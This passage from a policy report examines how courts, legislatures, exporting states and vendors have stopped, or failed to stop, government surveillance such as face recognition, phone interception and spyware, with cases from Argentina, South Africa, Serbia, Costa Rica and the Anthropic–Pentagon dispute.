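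This case passes the test because the government wanted its system back and has not been able to use it. But the three conditions do not require the city to delete the biometric data it collected or compensate the people it wrongly stopped. The ruling has also not stopped face recognition elsewhere in Argentina. Systems are running in the province of Salta and the municipality of Tigre, and Brodersen reports new projects in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. The city has kept adding cameras and won't disclose where they are, so Amnesty and local groups had to use Google's street images to map those around the National Congress, where many protests take place.

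Argentina's national government has gone furthest in using face recognition. Amnesty International found that the government had bought a licence for Clearview AI, an American service that matches faces against photographs collected from the internet, and had adopted rules for using face recognition after an event. Another protocol lets federal forces identify demonstrators and collect information about them. When Amnesty asked how the security forces used face recognition, the security ministry withheld part of the answer, citing national security. The Buenos Aires ruling concerned one city's live system, so it does not apply to a national agency that searches a photograph of a march.

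### South Africa: a ruling that lapsed

South Africa's Constitutional Court considered phone interception in a case brought by the investigative newsroom amaBhungane and its reporter Sam Sole. According to CPJ (2021), Sole had evidence that the state had intercepted his conversations with a source while he was reporting on former president Jacob Zuma. Most targets never get such evidence, and the law did not require anyone to tell them that their calls had been intercepted.

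On 4 February 2021 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's interception law violated the constitution in five ways. The judges who approved interceptions were not independent enough. The state did not notify targets afterwards. Only the agency asking for an order was heard, with nothing to make up for the target's absence. The rules for storing, sharing and destroying intercepted material were inadequate. Journalists and lawyers were not adequately protected. The court also found that no law authorised the State Security Agency's bulk surveillance, in which it collected the phone and internet traffic crossing the country's borders and searched it for particular terms. amaBhungane's *amaB wins battle against spying abuse as ConCourt declares bulk surveillance unlawful* (2021) says that the agency would have to stop this immediately.

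The bulk surveillance ruling is the clearest attempt to end a use of surveillance, although outsiders can do little to check whether the agency complied. The court also gave Parliament 36 months to repair the law on ordinary interception and imposed two temporary rules. An agency had to tell the judge if its target was a journalist or a lawyer. It also had to notify every target within 90 days of the end of the surveillance, unless a judge allowed a delay of up to two years.

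*President of the Republic of South Africa v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2025), a judgment of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, describes what happened next. Parliament passed a bill in December 2023, two months before the deadline. President Cyril Ramaphosa had not signed it by the deadline of 3 February 2024, and the temporary rules expired that day. His legal advisers had believed the rules would last until a new law took effect, and they learned of the mistake from an official's letter almost seven months later. In November 2024 he sent the bill back to Parliament because he thought it did too little to fix the defects, especially on notifying targets.

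The term of the judge who approved interceptions ended in September 2024, and the government could not appoint another under rules that the court had struck down. For more than ten months nobody could issue an interception order, even against suspected kidnappers or terrorists, and requests piled up.

On 25 July 2025 the court fixed the system by requiring the justice minister to appoint three retired judges nominated by the Chief Justice, each for a single two-year term. It also restored the two temporary rules, this time with no expiry date, so the protection will no longer lapse when politicians delay, as it did under the 2021 order.

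The repair covers the judges' independence, notification, and journalists and lawyers, but not what agencies do with intercepted material. Ramaphosa had asked for rules limiting how long they could keep data and who could see it, but the court said such rules weren't necessary at that stage. So when an agency lawfully intercepts a call for one purpose, there is still no adequate rule against using it for another.

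This case partly passes the test, because targets of interception now have a right to learn of it, which gives them the evidence they need to sue. But neither ruling limits street cameras or the face-recognition equipment that the police have since tried to buy.

### Serbia and Costa Rica: stopping at the draft and at the door

Serbia's police obtained a smart camera system from Huawei before any law clearly allowed them to use its face recognition. The interior ministry published bills to authorize it in 2021 and December 2022. The government withdrew the second bill on 26 December 2022, after two public sessions and an extension of the consultation requested by civic groups, according to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*. The foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, had argued since the purchase was announced that the system had no basis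 in the constitution. EDRi's *Serbia* (2023) notes that both bills were dropped at the hearing stage, before parliament could vote.

Campaigners therefore won without a court ruling or a majority in parliament. The ministry had to publish a draft and hear objections, and the government apparently decided that the law was not worth the dispute. But it still announced "broad consultations" on a new draft and said it wanted everyone to understand the law's purpose. Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) points out that the bills would also have given police officers more powers and politicians more influence over the police, so face recognition may not have been the only reason the government backed down.

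Withdrawing the bills kept face recognition from becoming lawful, but it is unclear whether any use of the cameras ended. The cameras stayed up, and police could still run face recognition secretly without a law. The withdrawal also had no effect on other tools, such as the equipment Serbian police have used to search activists' phones.

In Costa Rica, the surveillance consisted of linking databases. President Carlos Alvarado's office had a data analysis unit, and on 21 February 2020 the government published a decree setting it up. The Tico Times' *Prosecutor's Office raids Costa Rican Presidency for alleged violation of citizens' privacy* (2020) reports that prosecutors searched the presidential offices, the planning ministry and four private homes a week later. They were investigating eight people, including the president, and seized two of his phones and a computer.

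Alvarado admitted mistakes, but told a legislative inquiry a year later that the unit was a "responsible, transparent initiative" to base policy on data, according to The Tico Times' *President Alvarado testifies in response to data-collection controversy* (2021). The minister of the presidency, Victor Morales, said that the unit never had access to bank accounts, salaries or medical and tax records, and that the decree was badly drafted. He may have been right that the decree covered more than the unit did. But it made public what the office wanted permission to do, and without it there might have been no investigation.

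This case also passes the test because the unit closed. However, the decree, the raid, the resignations and the closure came so close together that public anger alone might have closed the unit without the prosecutors.

### What the successes have in common

The table sets these cases beside the failures in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Case | How outsiders could check the facts | When the check came | What stopped |
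|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | Registry logs and an expert's examination of the system | After a year of use, with the system switched off | The city's live face recognition |
| South Africa | A journalist's evidence of his own interception | After years of use | Legal cover for bulk surveillance |
| Serbia | A published draft law and public hearings | After the camera purchase, before a law allowed face recognition | Two bills |
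| Costa Rica | A published decree, then seized devices | A week after the decree | The data unit |
| Kenya, Mokaya's phone records | Testimony from a Safaricom witness | During a criminal trial | One prosecution |
| Nigeria, men taken from a vehicle | Court proceedings | During detention | Nothing, because the agency ignored the order |
| Uganda, camera loan | Papers that were mostly classified | Before the purchase | Nothing |

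Acting early helps less than one might expect. Uganda's MPs acted before the main purchase and stopped nothing, while the Buenos Aires judges acted three years after the launch and succeeded. The judges also benefited from ruling when the system was already off, which led Gallardo to reason that an injunction could not harm the public interest. It is easier for a judge to keep cameras off than to switch off working ones, which means considering the fugitives who might escape. Campaigners could use other pauses in the same way, such as a long breakdown or a dispute over payment.

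Access to records matters more, especially records that the police don't control. The Buenos Aires police could have edited their own files, and someone did delete some. But every request for a photograph was also recorded at the identity registry, which belonged to the national interior ministry. The city and national governments were political rivals, and the city had even requested data on the interior minister, Eduardo de Pedro. The registry therefore had little reason to protect the city.

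Kenya's planned face-recognition system will use the National Registration Bureau's database, so police searches could leave a similar record there. A Kenyan judge could ask the bureau which people the police had searched for and compare the answer with warrants and case files. This check has a weakness, because Kenya's national government runs both the police and the bureau. Parliament could address it by requiring the bureau to copy its logs to a court or an auditor as the searches happen.

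The Buenos Aires case was possible because the rules on standing, the right to bring a case, let ODIA sue without proving that the police had searched for any particular person. Two residents who joined the case did not learn that the city had requested their data too until they saw the registry's records. If only known victims had been allowed to sue, the two could not have gone to court without evidence that only the court could get for them.

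Court oversight doesn't help if agencies ignore the rulings. In South Africa, the ministers responsible for the police and state security both supported the request to restore the interception system, which suggests that their agencies needed a judge's signature in practice. A Nigerian judge with full access to the logs would still need the power to punish officials who disobey.

Most of these systems were stopped without a judge having to overrule a claim about terrorism. Buenos Aires was looking for fugitives, and Costa Rica's unit was meant to improve public policy. Kenya's High Court, by contrast, reviewed a counterterrorism law and let section 36A stand. South Africa's interception law covers threats to national security, and the court still found it unconstitutional. But apart from bulk surveillance, which no law had authorised, the court left the agencies' powers in place and added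 conditions.

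## What exporting states and vendors have stopped

An exporting country can stop the sale of a surveillance tool before the buyer's police misuse it, mainly through dual-use export control, the licensing of goods that have both civil and security uses. It can also blacklist a company, put conditions on aid or prosecute a seller, and a vendor can cut off its own customer. As with courts in buying countries, the test is whether any of this changed what the police or an intelligence agency did. Most of these powers, however, apply at the time of sale, before mission creep begins.

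### The EU's rule for unlisted tools

A company in the EU needs its national government's permission to export surveillance tools on the EU's control list, including phone interception equipment, internet-monitoring systems and software for delivering spyware. New products appear faster than officials can list them, so the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation added a "catch-all" rule for unlisted tools. If a company knows that such a tool is intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must tell the licensing authority, which can then require a licence. The authority can also require one based on its own information.

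The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) leave most of a safe city system outside this rule. They exclude cameras that film people in public places because these don't take data from an information or telecommunication system. Face recognition software is covered only if its makers designed it mainly for covert surveillance. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, doubts that software fed by visible street cameras could qualify.

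The guidelines leave two openings. A system that joins cameras to AI could count, even though the cameras alone do not. Surveillance in a public place can also count as covert if someone diverts the data to purposes that the people on camera don't know about, which is close to mission creep. But the rule depends on what the makers designed the product for, which doesn't change when police later use it for something else.

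The exporter must also have "positive knowledge" of the planned misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. The guidelines expect companies to look into matters such as the buyer's human rights record. But an interior ministry that says it wants a system for counterterrorism will probably give the seller nothing definite to report, and a seller that wants the contract has little reason to investigate. SIPRI found in 2024 that exporters and governments had rarely used the rule, probably because companies were unsure how to apply it.

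EU governments rarely refuse licences for surveillance tools. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications in 2024, of which 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. Governments granted 293 licences and refused 13, about 4% of decisions. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20. Licensing may stop more sales than this suggests, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. But the Commission does not link the refusals to any of the 71 destinations, so outsiders cannot tell which sales governments stopped.

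Sales that exporting states and vendors allowed are easier to identify than those they stopped. Between 2018 and 2023, Bulgaria licensed Circles, which sells phone-location and interception systems, to export to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to rights violators* (2026). The licences don't prove that Circles shipped anything. Separate Bulgarian data in Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) list Uganda among the destinations for surveillance technology between 2020 and 2023 but don't name the seller. Bulgaria's economy minister told Human Rights Watch that the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses".

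Poland licensed interception equipment for Rwanda in 2023. Its ministry said it had examined the risk of human rights violations and found none. That finding is hard to accept, because Human Rights Watch says Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

Sweden's licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that export rules may not cover the phone extraction tools exported by MSAB, a Swedish rival of Cellebrite, because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. This has some logic, since people usually know when police have taken their phones. But it could exempt the type of tool that left traces on Boniface Mwangi's phone in Kenya.

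The Commission publishes figures for types of tool separately from figures for destinations, and says that combining them could reveal confidential information about the few companies in the market. Human Rights Watch wants governments to report the tool, exporter, destination and decision for each application. The companies would lose some secrecy, but without these details nobody outside government can check whether the rule works. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their data, and only seven supplied any.

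The European Commission (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole EU Dual-Use Regulation in June. The public consultation closed on 15 October, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*.

### Italy and Israel withdraw permission

Italy took a tougher line with Hacking Team, the spyware maker whose leaked files confirmed that Ethiopia was a customer. In spring 2016 the government revoked the company's global licence, a single permission to sell to many countries. *Il Fatto Quotidiano* reported that Hacking Team would need separate approval for each of 46 countries, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). The decision followed the leak and a crisis with Egypt, another customer, over the torture and murder there of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate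 student. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* describes both as background, but Motherboard's *Hacking Team has lost its license to export spyware* reports that the government's reason was unclear.

Hacking Team stayed in business after losing the licence. Its spokesman expected to get approvals for sales outside the EU, and Motherboard quotes an email in which the chief executive wrote, "we will carry on". Privacy International reports that Italy later cancelled another surveillance export to Egypt, so the government used its power to stop individual sales. But Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs, still sells spyware. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus to Memento's product.

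*Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) reported in November 2021 that, after that year's Pegasus scandal, the ministry had cut the number of countries allowed to buy Israeli cyber tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico were missing from the new list. *Israel slashes list of countries that can buy cyber tech* (Reuters, 2021) notes that Calcalist, the newspaper behind the report, did not disclose its sources.

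In December 2021 Israel also began requiring buyers to promise that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. An appendix adds that expressing an opinion or criticising the state is not in itself terrorism (Forrester, 2021). Few other export rules address the legal definition of a terrorist, which is one of the points at which a tool's purpose can change. But a government could get round the appendix by accusing its opponents of violence, as Egypt does with the Muslim Brotherhood.

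Israel's shorter export list doesn't stop a company from selling through an office in another country. Circles belongs to the same group as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, but exports from Bulgaria. Its Bulgarian licences cover Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, all of which Israel reportedly dropped from its list. The licences date from 2018 to 2023, but the published account doesn't give dates for each country, so these may predate Israel's decision. Citizen Lab has also found traces of Cellebrite's Israeli-made tools in Jordan and Kenya. Israel's list may not cover tools that extract data from phones, or the police may have bought them before 2021.

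Israel has since moved to make defence exports easier. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announces that licensing will be simpler for most unclassified defence products and that companies will be able to market to more countries without a licence. Herzog, an Israeli law firm, expected some of the changes during 2026. The reform is not specific to surveillance tools, so it may leave the limits on spyware in place.

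### Blacklists

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that nobody may supply with certain American goods or technology without a licence. A listed company can still sell its own products abroad, so the list hurts it only to the extent that it relies on American parts, software or investors.

The US Commerce Department added Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, to its Entity List in October 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. According to its annual reports, Hikvision's revenue grew from 57.7 billion yuan that year to 92.5 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the listing, and the totals don't show whether sales lost in the West moved to Africa. But African governments can still buy the cameras with Chinese tied loans. Uganda went ahead with Huawei's cameras in Kampala even though the department had listed Huawei five months before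 Hikvision.

NSO Group, listed in November 2021, was more vulnerable. Within weeks, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts. Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US lobbying pay off under Trump* puts the cost of NSO's lobbying campaign at $7.6 million or more between 2020 and 2024. Spending on that scale suggests that the listing hurt the company, although some of the money was spent before the listing. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to SpyLedger (2026), a website that tracks spyware companies.

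The department listed another Israeli spyware maker, Candiru, at the same time. Candiru renamed itself Saito Tech, and an American firm bought it for $30 million in April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *How little we know about spyware makers' government ties* cites an Israeli report that the deal was meant to bypass the restrictions, although the company was still listed when the article appeared.

The clearest success is Sandvine, the Canadian company that sold Pakistan an internet-monitoring system. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in February 2024 because customers had used its products for censorship and to target activists, then removed it that October. By then Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024).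 The bureau runs the list and has an interest in the list's reputation, and the announcement doesn't name the countries or mention who replaced Sandvine there. Still, no camera company is known to have given up so many markets. Sandvine could rebuild its business around customers in democracies, while Hikvision has a huge home market that the United States can't close.

The US Treasury can go further by freezing a company's assets and barring Americans from doing business with it. In 2024 it imposed sanctions on Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, whose customers had included Egypt's intelligence services and a Sudanese paramilitary group, according to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*. At the end of 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three people linked to the group, The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives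 tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports. In a letter published by Senator Bennet's office (2026), senators objected and asked for a briefing.

The United States still uses trade blacklists in late 2026, but for other purposes. Their use depends on the president's priorities, so it can lapse even when the abuse continues. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is delaying listings an interagency panel had approved, to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the Commerce Department did add Megaspeed, a Singapore company caught up in a scandal over Nvidia's AI chips (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

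### Aid and criminal charges

Some African governments have received surveillance equipment as aid. The EU's trust fund for Africa, set up in 2015 mainly to reduce irregular migration, paid for border surveillance and biometric identity systems. In Niger it allocated €11.5 million for equipment including drones, cameras, a wiretapping centre and a device that imitates a phone mast. Privacy International and other groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

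In late 2022 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not done enough to ensure that the projects' effects on human rights were assessed, and suggested that it require a proper assessment in future. An assessment before payment could catch a risky project earlier than any court, and the donor has leverage at that point because the money is a gift. But the Ombudsman can't bind the Commission, and the fund's deadline for signing contracts had passed at the end of 2021, so the finding stopped no deliveries and remains a recommendation for later aid.

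Serbia's case shows why donors need to check on equipment after they hand it over. Amnesty International found that Norway had paid for some of the Cellebrite tools that Serbian police received, through a project to help Serbia fight crime. Police later used such tools on activists and a journalist. The grant could have required Serbia to return the tools or let auditors inspect their use, but Norway would have had to keep monitoring after the project ended to enforce this.

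Criminal law can punish a seller years after a sale. Four executives of the French company Amesys, which later became Nexa Technologies, faced charges in 2021 of complicity in torture over surveillance sales to Libya and Egypt. The charges came after Libya's government had fallen and years after Egypt got its system. The executives deny the charges, and the cases were still open in May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. Such cases are difficult because prosecutors must link a system to particular victims and show that the sellers knew what the buyer would do.

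German prosecutors accused managers of FinFisher, whose spyware Uganda had bought, of exporting to Turkey without a licence, a simpler charge because it does not require proof that anyone was tortured. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 during the investigation, and prosecutors charged four former managers the next year. The case depended on a licensing rule that the government had not used to stop the sale.

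In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, over the use of the company's spyware on Greek journalists, politicians and business people. He has indicated he is appealing, according to Human Rights Watch. The victims lived in Greece and could press their case there, but an Egyptian dissident in a Cairo prison has far less chance of getting a European court to act.

### When the vendor cuts off the customer

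A vendor can refuse new licences, updates and technical support. This is the tool best suited to mission creep, because the company can respond to what a customer has already done and doesn't need a government to agree on what counts as repression.

In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's product to open the phones of a journalist and activists, and had installed spyware on some of them. In February 2025 Cellebrite announced that it had stopped the relevant customers in Serbia from using its products, but it didn't name the agencies or say how long the ban would last. Days later Amnesty reported that police had opened a student protester's phone on 25 December, nine days after Amnesty's first report. Bad publicity had evidently not deterred the police, which makes the company's decision more important.

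It is harder to establish whether the police then stopped searching activists' phones, because the equipment can keep working after the vendor cuts off a customer, as it did in Russia. Without updates, a police force should gradually lose access to newer phones, but it can still open older ones. Cellebrite has taken no comparable public step over the Citizen Lab findings in Jordan and Kenya.

Cellebrite acted in Serbia after an outside laboratory documented the abuse in detail. A safe city vendor could get similar evidence only if it inspected the search logs or somebody leaked them. Huawei says customers are responsible for how they use its systems, so it has no reason to ask for the logs.

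### China's draft controls on AI exports

Chinese companies supply most of the camera systems, so Beijing could do more than Brussels or Washington to restrict them. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, so it could in principle apply to a model running in a foreign command centre.

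China's draft export rules are unlikely to prevent buyers from misusing cameras. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Ordinary face-matching software is an old product that many companies sell, so China's worry about American rivals gives it little reason to keep the software at home. The known rules don't make permission depend on whether the buyer's police track the opposition. Beijing also says that it does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and refusing a sale because of such tracking would be interference.

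If the controls covered recognition software, they would have a useful side effect, because officials would have to look at each sale. According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese ministry could then know which governments had bought what. It would probably use this to protect China's interests, which may sometimes include avoiding a scandal abroad.

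### A seller's conditions, refused

Sellers can also limit use in the contract. The best-known case is a domestic sale in the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about exports. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence contracts.

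On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). The argument has some merit, because an army is vulnerable in wartime if it relies on software that the maker can restrict. The government, as the buyer, was also making the argument for avoiding dependence on vendors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

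In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The company could therefore contest the penalty, but it has not escaped it. There is also no evidence that Anthropic's conditions prevented any surveillance. The Pentagon already had three other suppliers, since in July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

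The Pentagon case probably overstates what a company would risk by setting similar conditions for a foreign interior ministry. The ministry could cancel the contract and tell its allies, but it couldn't brand the seller a security risk in the seller's home market. Camera companies accept broad purposes such as "public security" because their customers want them and competitors offer them, and few have tested what would happen if they insisted on narrower ones.

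### Do buyers simply change supplier?

If every refused buyer finds another seller, export controls only change who profits. Some cases support this objection. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan had replaced Sandvine's internet-monitoring system in 2023 with one from Geedge, the Chinese company whose files later leaked. The switch came before the US listing, so the listing didn't cause it, but the switch shows that a replacement was available. Egypt's intelligence services became Intellexa customers after Italy tightened its export controls, although they might have bought Predator anyway.

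| Buyer | Earlier supplier | What the buyer had next | Who could have stopped that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Hacking Team, Italy | Predator, from Intellexa | Greece and other states where the group operated |
| Pakistan | Sandvine, Canada | A Geedge system | China |
| Russia | Cellebrite, Israel | Its existing Cellebrite equipment | Nobody, once it had the equipment |
| Serbia | Cellebrite, Israel | Not known | Not known |
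| The Pentagon (domestic) | Anthropic, United States | Contracts with three other AI companies | Those companies |

The cases differ in who could have prevented the switch. Egypt's French, Italian and Greek-based suppliers all operated within the EU, so a common policy on refusals could have blocked several of them at once. But national governments decide on licences separately, and a company refused in one state can try to operate from another. Pakistan's replacement came from China, where no European or American licence applies. An EU refusal could still have delayed the purchase or raised its price.

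Some tools are also easier to replace than others. Many companies make street cameras, but far fewer can break into a new iPhone without its owner noticing. An agency that loses access to the best spyware may have to use a consumer product that laboratories detect more easily, like the one on the Kenyan filmmakers' phones. Controls on phone-hacking tools can therefore help victims even when agencies find a substitute.

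A camera seller's leverage comes mainly from the repairs and updates that follow the first delivery. Exporting states could license these separately and for short periods. Each of Bulgaria's licences to Circles lasted a year, so officials had a regular opportunity to ask what a customer had done since the previous licence. A government that checked search logs at each renewal could respond to mission creep after the cameras were installed.
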